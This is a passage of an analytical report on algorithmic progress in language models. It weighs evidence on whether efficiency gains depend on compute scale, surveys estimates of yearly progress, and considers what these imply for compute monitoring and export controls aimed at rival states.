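Sanderson and colleagues classified well-known methods as compute-dependent or compute-independent, then tested some of them. These classes correspond closely to scale-dependent and scale-independent. From published results, they estimated a gain of 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, both of which they classified as compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods gave less than 2 each. If the classification is right, the largest gains depend on compute.

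They then trained small language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Several of the methods concern attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each piece of text to the others. Sparse attention considers only some of the earlier text, multi-query attention stores less information about the earlier text, and FlashAttention does the same calculation while moving less data inside the chip. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

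| Method | Class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

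Sanderson and colleagues read the first two rows as confirming their framework, since both methods hurt the smaller model and were roughly neutral in the larger one. But neither method improved either model. The experiments also did not compare the Transformer with older networks or test mixture of experts, the two methods the argument depends on. Critics also object that multi-query attention is a poor example, because its purpose is to make finished models cheaper to run. Sanderson and colleagues report that it left training speed almost unchanged but made one part of a model about 12 times faster in use, a benefit that a test of training efficiency does not measure.

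The table is also inconsistent. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542). Under Sanderson and colleagues' definition, a method that ends up below the baseline's loss must have a gain of at least 1, but they report 0.96. Multi-query attention has the same problem. The reported rise towards 1 may therefore understate the actual rise or reflect a calculation error.

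The combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, which seems inconsistent with calling them compute-independent. The decline could be an artefact, because the experiments covered only two model sizes and the training runs stopped after 50,000 steps, whereas a full run takes about 600,000. If the decline is real, a state with little compute would benefit from these methods more than a state with a lot.

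### Mixture of experts

Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as scale-independent and, relying on older publications, put its gain at a factor of 2 at most. Forethought thinks this understates their case that gains grow with scale, because in newer experiments the gains from mixture of experts are larger and increase with compute.

The most thorough of these experiments come from the Chinese company Ant Group. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models to compare mixture-of-experts designs with dense ones, at budgets from about 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The gains from mixture-of-experts were larger when the model used a smaller share of its experts for each piece of text, and for any given design they grew with compute. The fitted formula predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP for a model that uses about 3 percent of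 its experts at a time.

To check this, Tian and colleagues trained two larger models on the same trillion tokens, or pieces of text. One was dense, meaning it used all of its 6.1 billion parameters for each token. The other had 17.5 billion parameters but used only 0.85 billion for each token, so it took about a seventh of the compute, and it did slightly better. This is good evidence for the size of the gain at that scale, but weaker evidence on whether the gain grows with scale, because it is a single comparison.

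The fitted coefficients imply that the gain for such a design grows modestly, by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute, whereas the Transformer's gain over the LSTM nearly doubles. At the slower rate, a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP would still be between 4 and 5 at 10^20. If that rate held at the frontier, growth measured against dense Transformers would be roughly 15 percent a year, rather than the zero that Gundlach and colleagues show.

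Other researchers have disagreed even about whether the gain grows or shrinks with scale. *Scaling Laws Across Model Architectures* (2024) describes a 2022 formula in which the benefit of extra experts declines as models grow. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024) traces that result to the experimental design. The earlier researchers trained every model on the same amount of text, so their larger models were undertrained, and undertrained mixture-of-experts models can do worse than dense ones. When model size and the amount of training text are both optimized, the advantage over dense models only increases with scale. Forethought reads the fine-grained study as putting the gain at 20 for 10^20 FLOP, several times what Tian and colleagues' formula implies for that amount of compute.

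*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical analysis, describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law rather than the exponents, so the gain would be about the same at every scale. On balance, the experiments suggest that the gain grows with scale, but its size and rate of growth are uncertain.

Mixture of experts reduces the compute a model needs but also increases the memory it needs. Ant Group's model needed a seventh of the compute of the dense model it was compared with, but had almost three times as many parameters to store. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) treats chip memory as a limiting factor alongside compute. A developer short of compute may find the method attractive, but would still need enough chips, or chips with enough memory, to store all the experts.

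### Better recipes or better data?

All of these experiments changed the model and kept the data fixed. But the definition of algorithmic progress includes better data, and some researchers think better data accounts for most of the progress. They point out that Qwen3, a Chinese model family from 2025, has almost the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. They attribute most of the difference to training text that resembles the tasks people want models to perform.

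An Epoch AI author finds this plausible. Their best guess is that progress of all kinds has made training about ten times more efficient each year. At that rate, training would have become about a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two models' designs do not seem different enough to explain a gain that large.

An experiment published in September 2026 directly tested whether gains grow with scale. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose one open model recipe, including its architecture, optimizer and learning-rate schedule, and one public text dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They then trained models that combined recipes from some years with data from others, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model. Because losses on different datasets cannot be fairly compared,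 they scored the models on ten relatively easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

At 10^19 FLOP, the change in data from 2019 to 2025 gave a 12.0-fold gain and the change in recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. An H100 at full speed performs 10^19 FLOP in less than three hours, so almost anyone can obtain and observe the twelvefold gain from better data without a large cluster.

The experimenters describe the gains from recipe and data as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores. This does not mean the compute savings multiply. The experimenters also report that changing recipe and data together gives a gain of 1.57 times a year. That compounds to about 15 times over six years, whereas the product of the separate gains, 12.0 and 3.7, is 44. As with the ablations by Gundlach's group, multiplying the separate gains gives a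 total about three times too high.

The choice of tests also affects the result. Models trained on The Pile, a varied collection that includes legal opinions, patents and computer code, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText. The Pile's variety probably helps little on multiple-choice questions in plain English. Some of the measured data gain may therefore reflect a closer match between the newer text and these particular tests. People who credit progress mainly to data would accept this, since by better data they mean data that more closely matches the desired tasks. But it makes the figure of 12 hard to apply to other abilities.

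The small scale of the experiments may also hide much of what recipes contribute. The experimenters suggest that many changes to model design mattered because they made large runs possible at all. Large runs can become unstable, run out of memory or take impractically long, and a model trained for a few hours on one chip meets few of these problems. Gundlach and colleagues also note that some of the changes they tested saved little compute but made training much more stable. Such methods fit the realization premise well, because a developer with 10,000 chips needs them and a developer with one chip has no use for them. A compute-equivalent gain measured in small runs leaves out almost all of their benefit.

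### Whether data gains last at large scale

The data gain of 12 would support the realization premise only if it kept growing with compute. Much of the improvement in public datasets comes from filtering, which discards low-quality documents before training, and the evidence suggests that the gain from filtering does not keep growing. Filtering leaves less text, so a large run must either reread the same documents many times or include worse ones.

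*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) showed this effect in models trained on captioned images. In the shortest training runs, models did best when trained on only the top 10 to 20 percent of the data and worst when trained on the top 40 percent. In runs 20 times longer, the order reversed because repeated examples had stopped being useful.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested the extreme case of no filter. They drew a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1 percent of the text. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results of the six with little compute but the best with enough compute, provided that the model had at least about 330 million parameters and trained for long enough. Sufficiently large models even benefited from extra documents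 with randomly shuffled words.

Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison between no filter and one standard filter on samples of up to 10 billion tokens and extrapolated to a pool of 240 trillion. They estimate that using the whole pool may become the best choice at around 10^30 FLOP. The largest current runs use about 10^26 FLOP. The estimate is rough because the full pool is 24,000 times larger than their largest sample, but it suggests that some filtering will remain worthwhile for every developer for years.

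The strictest filters lose their value sooner as compute grows. One widely used dataset keeps about 3.8 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, too few for a trillion-parameter model under the Chinchilla rule. A frontier developer therefore has to loosen its filter, while a developer with a hundredth of the compute can keep using only the best text. This makes filtering a scale-dependent innovation whose gain shrinks with scale, which favours the state with less compute.

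Other improvements in data may behave differently. Neither the September 2026 experiment nor the filtering studies examined text written by AI systems or commissioned from human experts. Epoch AI notes that better data could in principle make the error curve steeper. Gundlach and colleagues cite theoretical work in which carefully chosen data makes error fall faster than any power law, but they found only moderate differences between common web datasets.

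### What a state with less compute could still gain

These experiments contradict the realization premise if it means that large gains appear *only* with large compute. In Forethought's calculation for 2017 to 2025, a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP, which an H100 performs in about 17 minutes, would still have gained a factor of 155, compared with 21,400 for one who kept up with the frontier. Most of the 155 comes from the Transformer, the strongest example of a scale-dependent method. The twelvefold gain from better data is also available at small scale.

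A weaker form of the premise does have support. Some of the largest gains grow substantially with compute, so a state with less compute realizes a smaller share of them. The fitted curves allow a rough estimate of how much smaller. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the compute used to train the Transformer, or about sixfold for a hundredfold increase. For mixture of experts, Ant Group's formula implies that the gain grows only about 1.6-fold over the same hundredfold range.

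Suppose a leading state trains at 10^26 FLOP, a rival trains at 10^24, and only the rival discovers a method as scale-dependent as the Transformer was. If the method would make the leader's training 60 times as compute-efficient, it makes the rival's 10 times as efficient. The rival's next model then matches an old-method run of 10^25 FLOP, and its disadvantage shrinks from a hundredfold to tenfold without any more chips. With a method that behaved like mixture of experts, the rival would get more than 60 percent of the gain the leader would get.

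The slopes behind this estimate come from runs far below 10^24 FLOP and from methods that developers published and kept using. The gain from the next important method could grow faster with compute than the Transformer's, and the rival would then benefit less until it built more compute. But for the rival to gain nothing in this example, the gain from a method worth a factor of 60 at 10^26 FLOP would have to grow more than sevenfold with each tenfold increase in compute, about three times the rate measured for the Transformer.

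## Trends across released models

The experiments described so far stop well below the scale of frontier models and leave out most of the work on data and post-training. Released models reflect both, so analysts can estimate algorithmic progress from records of each model's capabilities, training compute and release date. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth that remains after accounting for measurable inputs. Analysts attribute any improvement that more compute doesn't explain to better algorithms, so errors in the records also affect the estimate.

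### Two ways to estimate a yearly rate

The simpler method is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least training compute to date, and measure how fast that minimum falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives an example from the Chinese Qwen family. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later and performed better with 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, an elevenfold reduction. At that pace, the compute needed would fall about 47-fold in a year.

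Few models lie on each such line, so one unusual pair can distort it. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, this implies that training becomes 5^12, or about 244 million, times more efficient each year.

The other method fits one formula to many models at once. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains that this avoids having to pick a capability level, because the fitted rate in effect averages over all of them. In return, the analyst needs a lot of data and has to assume a scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly true. In a simplified form, the formula is

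capability = k · ln(compute) + g · (years elapsed) + constant,

where k is the return to compute and g is the yearly improvement at constant compute. One year of progress then does as much as multiplying compute by e^(g/k). Because k sits in the exponent, small errors in it matter a great deal. If g is 0.3, a k of 0.17 gives a yearly rate of about 6, while a k of 0.12 gives about 12.

### The estimates

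The usual baseline comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which fitted a more elaborate formula to over 200 models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given error on standard texts halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Compute requirements therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which most people round to 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the range as a factor of 2 to 6 a year. Epoch AI has since recalculated the interval with updated data and found it to be much wider.

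Ho and colleagues used their combined capability score instead of error on text. To find k, they compared models within families that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. Only three families had enough data, all of them Meta's Llama models, with four models each. Two imply yearly rates of 4 and 5, and the third implies 20. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the third but saw no strong reason to exclude it.

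Scher applied the simpler method to models from 2023 to 2025, using an index that averages ten tests. The yearly reduction in compute ranged from about twofold at one capability level to almost 30,000-fold at another. The median was 16-fold, and an average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted was 57-fold. The trend line for the largest reduction begins with Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute, and Scher concedes that nobody made a tenfold algorithmic improvement in that week. A commenter suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, both widely seen as using compute inefficiently, accounted for the whole result. When Scher removed them, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold.

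*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, made by pooling one estimate of the cost of running models with three of the cost of training them.

| Source | Central estimate of the yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, pretraining only | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, fitted formula | 6 | 1 to 50 |
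| Ho and colleagues, simpler method | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, overall judgement | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Anson Ho of Epoch AI, best guess in February 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| Tadepalli, pooled estimate | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The range in the first row is a statistical confidence interval, while Scher and Anson Ho give 80 percent intervals that express personal judgement. Almost every range includes both a factor of 2 and a factor of more than 10 per year, rates that would lead to very different policies.

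### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher's rates describe catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Progress at the frontier is the improvement in the best capability developers can get from a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure because finding out how far algorithms have come since 2012 would require training a model with 2012 methods and today's compute, which no one has done.

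Scher gives several reasons why catch-up may be the faster of the two. A follower knows that the goal is achievable, may have learned how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs. The first developer to reach a capability also often uses more compute than it needs to, so the follower may have more room to reduce it.

The two rates have different implications for the argument about foreign breakthroughs. Suppose a state matches last year's best American model with a sixtieth of the compute. If the state could have reached that capability first on a small cluster, that would contradict the realization premise for new advances. But the match is weak evidence of this, because a company with a large cluster had already demonstrated the capability. The match is much stronger evidence that a known capability will not stay confined to large clusters.

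### Compute that someone else spent

Distillation accounts for some of the speed of catch-up. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 40 percent fewer parameters. According to Epoch AI, training it took only 3 percent of BERT's compute. Analysts typically count only the smaller model's compute, which here implies a more than 30-fold gain in efficiency. But DistilBERT learned from BERT's outputs, so training both models took 103 percent of BERT's compute. Leaving out BERT's share makes its contribution look like algorithmic progress.

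Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach existing capabilities but doesn't necessarily provide new ones. In Anson Ho's example, a developer's largest model used 10^25 FLOP. Distilling that model would let the developer reach the same level of capability with less compute, but wouldn't let it reach a higher level with another 10^25 FLOP.

A follower's model that took little compute to train may thus depend on a large amount of compute in another country. If the teacher is the follower's own unreleased model, outsiders could in principle have monitored the clusters that trained it. If the teacher belongs to a foreign company, the follower needs only enough of its answers, and monitoring the follower's data centers will never reveal the compute used to train the teacher. An agency would learn more from the teacher's owner, who can see unusual patterns of use.

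Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models because they want to relate capability to the compute used in the final training run. Scher includes them, arguing that developers will in practice use existing models to train new ones, and notes that public information often doesn't reveal which models are distilled. Scher's choice is better for predicting when a rival will have a given capability, but it overstates the rate of progress the rival could have made alone.

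### Differences between laboratories

Fitting a formula to calendar time implies that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given date. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this is hard to believe, and that laboratories choose how much to scale up after seeing how good their algorithms are.

The direction of the error depends on how laboratories choose the amount of training data. If those with the best algorithms also use the most data, both improve their models, but an analyst who can't see the algorithms will attribute the whole improvement to data. The analyst will then overestimate the return to data and underestimate the rate of algorithmic progress. The opposite happens if a laboratory with excellent algorithms is content to lead with a modest dataset while its rivals use huge ones to keep up.

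Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The simulated true rate was 45 percent a year. The method estimated 16.5 percent when the correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Some evidence suggests that the estimates are too high. In controlled experiments, where algorithms stay fixed, the exponent that relates error to data is about 0.37, while the fit to released models gave about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, Whitfill calculates that the original estimate may be too high by a factor of around nine. The factor applies to the logarithmic growth rate, so a full correction would reduce a 2.7-fold yearly gain to a gain of about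 12 percent. Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The original researchers attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset.

Ho and colleagues avoid part of the problem by estimating k within families of models that share a training recipe, so the algorithms are the same for every model in the comparison. But the whole result is based on twelve models from one company.

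### Similar numbers for different things

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, considers three well-known rates of algorithmic progress that seem to confirm one another. The first is the baseline of roughly threefold a year, and the second is a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The third comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study by Gundlach's group of the cost of running a model at a given level of performance. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, they estimated an improvement of around threefold a year.

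Byrnes argues that the agreement is a coincidence. He thinks the baseline mostly reflects the Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs at larger scale, which Gundlach and colleagues measured. A commenter replies that the data include many models from after 2018 at different scales, which should in principle let a fit separate the effects of compute and algorithms, but grants that compute and time are so closely correlated that the results are very noisy.

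Amodei's figure may count some progress twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and its training runs drop from 60 to 40 percent of the hardware's full speed because a larger number of chips is harder to coordinate. Engineers then bring the speed back to 60 percent. The company might record this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but each chip is only as productive as it was before the expansion. An outsider who multiplied the recorded gain by the growth in chips would therefore overstate the total.

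*The Price of Progress* measures how fast the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls. Byrnes attributes most of this decline to distillation, in which small models learn from the largest ones and so improve as those do. The decline has no direct bearing on how much compute it takes to train a frontier model.

Byrnes thinks that, apart from the Transformer and the choice of good settings for it, improvements to the learning algorithm have added less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs about $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the software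 to the hardware and 8 from better data. These factors are guesses that multiply to the right total, so they show only that the account is possible. Critics also list dozens of recent methods that Gundlach's group didn't test, including an optimizer that one of them credits with a twofold gain on its own. Gundlach's group replies that these methods came after 2023, when its study ends.

Even if Byrnes is right about the causes, a rival can still benefit from better data and distillation. His argument mainly affects what an analyst should infer from a high rate of algorithmic progress. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year, that does not necessarily mean that researchers are making large discoveries every year, or that one of them is likely to make an unexpected one.

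### How soon a capability leaves the large clusters

Suppose a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today, roughly the scale of the largest known training runs. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it will reach 10^24 FLOP in ln(100)/ln(r) years. The last column of the table shows how much larger the biggest runs would become over the same period if they kept growing fivefold a year, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says they have.

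| Yearly factor | Time from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP | Growth of the largest runs meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | about 850-fold |
| 10 | 2 years | 25-fold |
| 60 | 1.1 years | about 6-fold |

A run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s working at 40 percent of full speed. By the power figures given earlier, those chips would draw around 36 megawatts. A run of 10^24 FLOP over the same period takes about 290 chips, or three dozen servers, and draws less than half a megawatt. Someone looking for large data centers would have a good chance of noticing the larger run but almost no chance of noticing the smaller one.

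Under the kind of treaty that Barnett considers, inspectors would have to keep lowering the compute threshold for the clusters they monitor. An intelligence agency faces the same problem without the power to inspect. If it watches for training runs above 10^26 FLOP because a worrying capability first appeared at that scale, the threshold may be out of date after one year or after four, and the evidence is too weak to determine which.

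The calculation covers only training. In Scher's example, the newer Qwen model used an eleventh of the older one's training compute but produced about seven times as much text to answer the same test questions. By Scher's preferred prices, running the test cost $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one, so the higher cost of use partly offset the saving in training. Scher thinks this matters little for dangerous capabilities, since a single task usually remains cheap, and cites a study in which a model produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. But a state that wanted to run millions of copies would still need many chips.

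### Whether the rates hold at fixed compute

All these rates come from a period when the largest training runs were growing rapidly. If gains depend on scale, the rates may not apply to a developer whose compute stays the same. Forethought estimates that efficiency at 10^18 FLOP doubled only every 13 months. If that rate also held at large scale, the fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP would stretch to about seven years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* includes a similar warning. Its rate implies a 22,000-fold gain, but no model in its dataset shows even a 10,000-fold gain. The paper also offers no compelling evidence that very small models using every modern method could match much larger ones.

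In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected test scores for about 7,000 versions of open models. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2 percent of models exceed, then checked whether later models exceeded this boundary. On four of six tests, covering knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the boundary barely moved from one period to the next. On difficult mathematics problems it kept rising, but among the newest models it rose mainly for those trained with the most compute, with little sign of improvement for those trained with less.

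The mathematics result is what one would expect if new methods worked best at large scale. The stability on the other tests is less informative than it looks, because most of the periods lasted only three months, and even at a tenfold yearly rate, three months of progress amounts to less than a doubling of compute. But Zhang and colleagues also tested 2,400 models missing from the original data, some released as late as March 2026, and the old boundary still held except in mathematics. This is difficult to reconcile with the rates of 16 to 60 that Scher found. The choice of tests may partly explain the difference. Scher's index gives a lot of weight to recent tests, including some that require tool use, and two years earlier hardly anyone was training models for them.

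There is also evidence that progress can continue without more compute. Anson Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year even though training compute had not grown much. Ho thought better data was a more likely explanation than methods that depend on scale.

Whether past rates of catch-up will continue also depends on whose compute is fixed. A state under export controls might stay at 10^24 FLOP while companies elsewhere keep scaling up, publish some of their methods and sell access to their models. Past rates are a reasonable guide for that state, because the developers who caught up in the past had the same advantages. They are a poor guide if everyone stops scaling, or if a state has to make its discoveries without help.

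### New methods or more compute

Trends across released models cannot separate the effect of new methods from that of more compute, because developers usually introduced better algorithms and larger training runs at the same time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributed between 60 and 95 percent of the improvement in performance to scaling, but this estimate assumes that the two effects are separable. If the realization premise is right, and a method delivers most of its gain only in a large run, there is no correct way to divide that gain between the method and the compute.

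The same uncertainty affects how analysts interpret any single foreign model. If a laboratory releases one that performs far better than its reported compute would suggest, it may have found a new method, but it may also have used better data, distilled a model from another country, let its own model reason for longer or reported less compute than it used. The yearly rates help only a little in choosing between these explanations, because analysts calculated them from earlier models with the same ambiguities. Analysts also relied almost entirely on released models, so the trend would not include a model that a state keeps secret.

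## Advances found with little compute

The discovery premise concerns finding a method rather than using it, so the most direct test is to look up how much compute researchers used to develop particular methods. Barnett did this in 2025 for 36 pretraining innovations that contributed to Meta's Llama 3 or the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Where the original paper gave enough detail, Barnett added up the FLOP used in its reported experiments and noted the speed of the hardware.

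### What 36 inventions cost

The largest measurable total is about 200,000 times the smallest. The table's last column converts some of the totals into time on a single server with 8 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed.

| Innovation | Year | FLOP in the original paper | Time on 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to cut text into tokens | 2015 | 9 × 10^18 | 47 minutes |
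| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 3.5 hours |
| Rotary encoding | 2021 | 1 × 10^20 | 8 hours |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 | 2 days |
| Chinchilla scaling | 2022 | 1 × 10^23 | 1 year |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 4 × 10^23 | 4 years |

Nine other innovations used almost no FLOP. Eight are more efficient ways to do the same calculation, so their inventors knew the answer would be identical and didn't have to train a model to check. Some still needed a lot of hardware. PTD-P, a method for splitting one training job among many chips, required machines as fast as about 480 H100s.

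Barnett then asked how many of the 36 advances could have been developed under a limit on compute. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, would have ruled out only about half. Limiting hardware to 8 H100s, which could do that much computation in a week, would also have ruled out only about half. Barnett's doubts about compute caps, described earlier, are based on these counts. By the same reasoning, American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which probably already own enough chips for this kind of research.

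The two caps rule out different methods, however. PTD-P passes the cap on FLOP but fails the one on hardware. By Barnett's figures, at most 14 of the 36 methods would have passed both. The half that pass the FLOP cap are also all older work. All eight methods from 2024 used more compute than GPT-2, and seven of them used more than 30 times as much.

Excluding innovations that used almost no FLOP, the total compute used for each one grew 2.53-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). The compute a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and the median among those that use significant compute will take 10^24 FLOP. Barnett accepts that caps at those levels might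 slow progress.

Even then, the typical invention would take 10 to 100 times less compute than developers used to train frontier models in 2025. An observer looking for frontier training runs would probably overlook 1,000 H100s, which draw about 1.25 megawatts by the power figures given earlier.

### The Transformer on one machine

The Transformer shows that an important discovery can take very little compute. Google researchers trained all the models in their 2017 paper on one machine with 8 P100s, an older Nvidia chip. The training took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, including trials with parts of the design removed or changed. One H100 at 40 percent of full speed performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so it would finish the same work in about 28 hours. Nobody who monitors data centers would notice a single chip running for that long and drawing less power than an electric kettle.

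The Transformer's gain also grew more with compute than that of any other method Gundlach and colleagues trained at several sizes. The Transformer is therefore the strongest example for the realization premise but a counterexample to the discovery premise, at least if that premise means that researchers can't find a major method without heavy compute.

The other large gain in the reconstruction by Gundlach's group came from Chinchilla scaling, which took about 2,600 times as much compute to develop as the Transformer. Its discoverers wanted to know how the best balance between model size and data changes as compute grows, and Kaplan and his colleagues had already reached a misleading answer from smaller models. The Transformer's inventors only had to show that their design beat existing ones on translation, and later researchers found out how well it scaled.

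### What the papers leave out

Barnett's figures cover only published experiments and leave out failed trials and early exploration, which may have used far more compute than the successes. For the Transformer, the omitted compute would have to be enormous for an outside observer to notice it. If Google's researchers had used 100 times as much compute as they reported, the total would occupy a single modern server for only about two weeks. For an innovation from 2024 that already took 10^23 FLOP, a much smaller multiplier would make the research noticeable. Ten times that amount would keep 1,000 H100s busy for a month.

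The figures also exclude the earlier research that each invention built on and most of the later work that tested it in larger models. Some papers in the catalogue include large-scale tests and others don't, so part of the difference in compute between two methods may reflect who did the testing. Barnett had no access to methods that companies such as OpenAI and Google kept to themselves, and these may have taken more compute to develop. The cap of 8 H100s would probably look more restrictive if the hardware data were complete. Barnett found no hardware figure for 13 innovations, ten of which used at least 10^22 FLOP, which would take 8 H100s more than a month.

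A simple count also gives a minor improvement the same weight as the Transformer. Barnett suggests that future work should compare the compute used to develop each innovation with its compute-equivalent gain. The effect on the conclusion is hard to predict, because one of the two largest gains that Gundlach's group identified took very little compute to develop and the other took a lot.

Barnett mainly replies to these objections that the papers record what researchers used when compute was plentiful, which may be much more than they needed. The totals are a lower bound on the compute they used, but not on the compute an invention requires. Under a cap, researchers would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, or let their machines run for longer. The catalogue offers some support for this view, since total FLOP rises with the speed of the available hardware, as one would expect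 if researchers tend to use whatever compute they have.

The reply that teams could have used less compute is stronger for some methods than for others. A team could probably have tested rotary encoding with a fraction of the compute it used, since the benefit shows up in tiny models. Cutting compute would have worked much less well for Chinchilla scaling, where small runs can give misleading results, or for PTD-P, which is designed for training across many chips.

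### A contest on eight chips

The NanoGPT speedrun is a record of small-scale research that includes more of the failures. In this public contest, founded by Keller Jordan, entrants use 8 H100s to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, as fast as they can. The model initially had 124 million parameters, the same as the smallest GPT-2. The first entry, in May 2024, took 45 minutes. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the record was 86 seconds.

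A commenter on the LessWrong post *how the nanogpt speedrun wr dropped by 20 in 3 months* had wrongly thought that progress in the contest was over after a 15-fold improvement in the first eight months or so. According to the post, many of the latest improvements had appeared only in the contest's code repository, so a catalogue based on papers would miss them.

The largest improvement came on 28 October 2026, when *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. Brunborg used the server's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in the training data, and gave the model the most common continuations as hints. The model learns how much weight to give them. The hints reduced the loss from between 3.4 and 4.6 to less than 0.2 on some passages, including lines from *Moby-Dick*, that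 occur only one to five times in the 37 billion tokens used to build the table. But most of the benefit came from more ordinary repeated phrases.

One person with one server found a sixfold gain that dozens of competitors had missed. This appears to be the kind of sudden advance that compute monitoring can't detect, but the contest rewards a low average loss on web text. Looking up familiar phrases lowers that loss but doesn't necessarily make a model better at reasoning or writing code. A large model also memorises more by itself, so the hints may help it less.

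### How fast small-scale methods improve

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses the contest to estimate that algorithms improved about 1.6-fold a year at a fixed model size and with fixed data. The estimate counts a roughly 30-fold saving in FLOP as seven years of research, from GPT-2 in 2019 to 2026, although contestants achieved it in about two. This is reasonable because the early entrants were mostly catching up on earlier research. Of the total speed-up, METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to methods that entrants imported from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to methods they adapted, and only 1.6 to methods they invented.

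Gundlach made the estimate before the record fell to 6.7 seconds. Training time has fallen about 400-fold since the first entry, or an average of 2.4-fold a year over the same seven years. But that figure measures time, and the latest gain depends on a lookup table that a count of the AI chips' FLOP would largely miss.

The figure of 1.6 is very close to the rate that Gundlach and colleagues' earlier paper implies for models trained with about 10^18 FLOP, but Gundlach warns against reading too much into the match. For 2019 to 2023, which both studies cover, the paper's experiments predict a total gain of 2.85-fold, while the contest's rate implies 6.77-fold. Gundlach suspects that some of the contest's methods do not carry over to larger models and that the paper missed some real innovations.

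None of the methods in the contest clearly shows gains that grow strongly with scale. Gains were similar on a second track with a larger, 350-million-parameter model, and slightly smaller in a test at 1.5 billion parameters than at 124 million. Jordan has said that some of the methods probably won't scale. Gundlach borrows the term "scale-specific" for tricks that help at only one model size, such as a learning rate tuned to that model.

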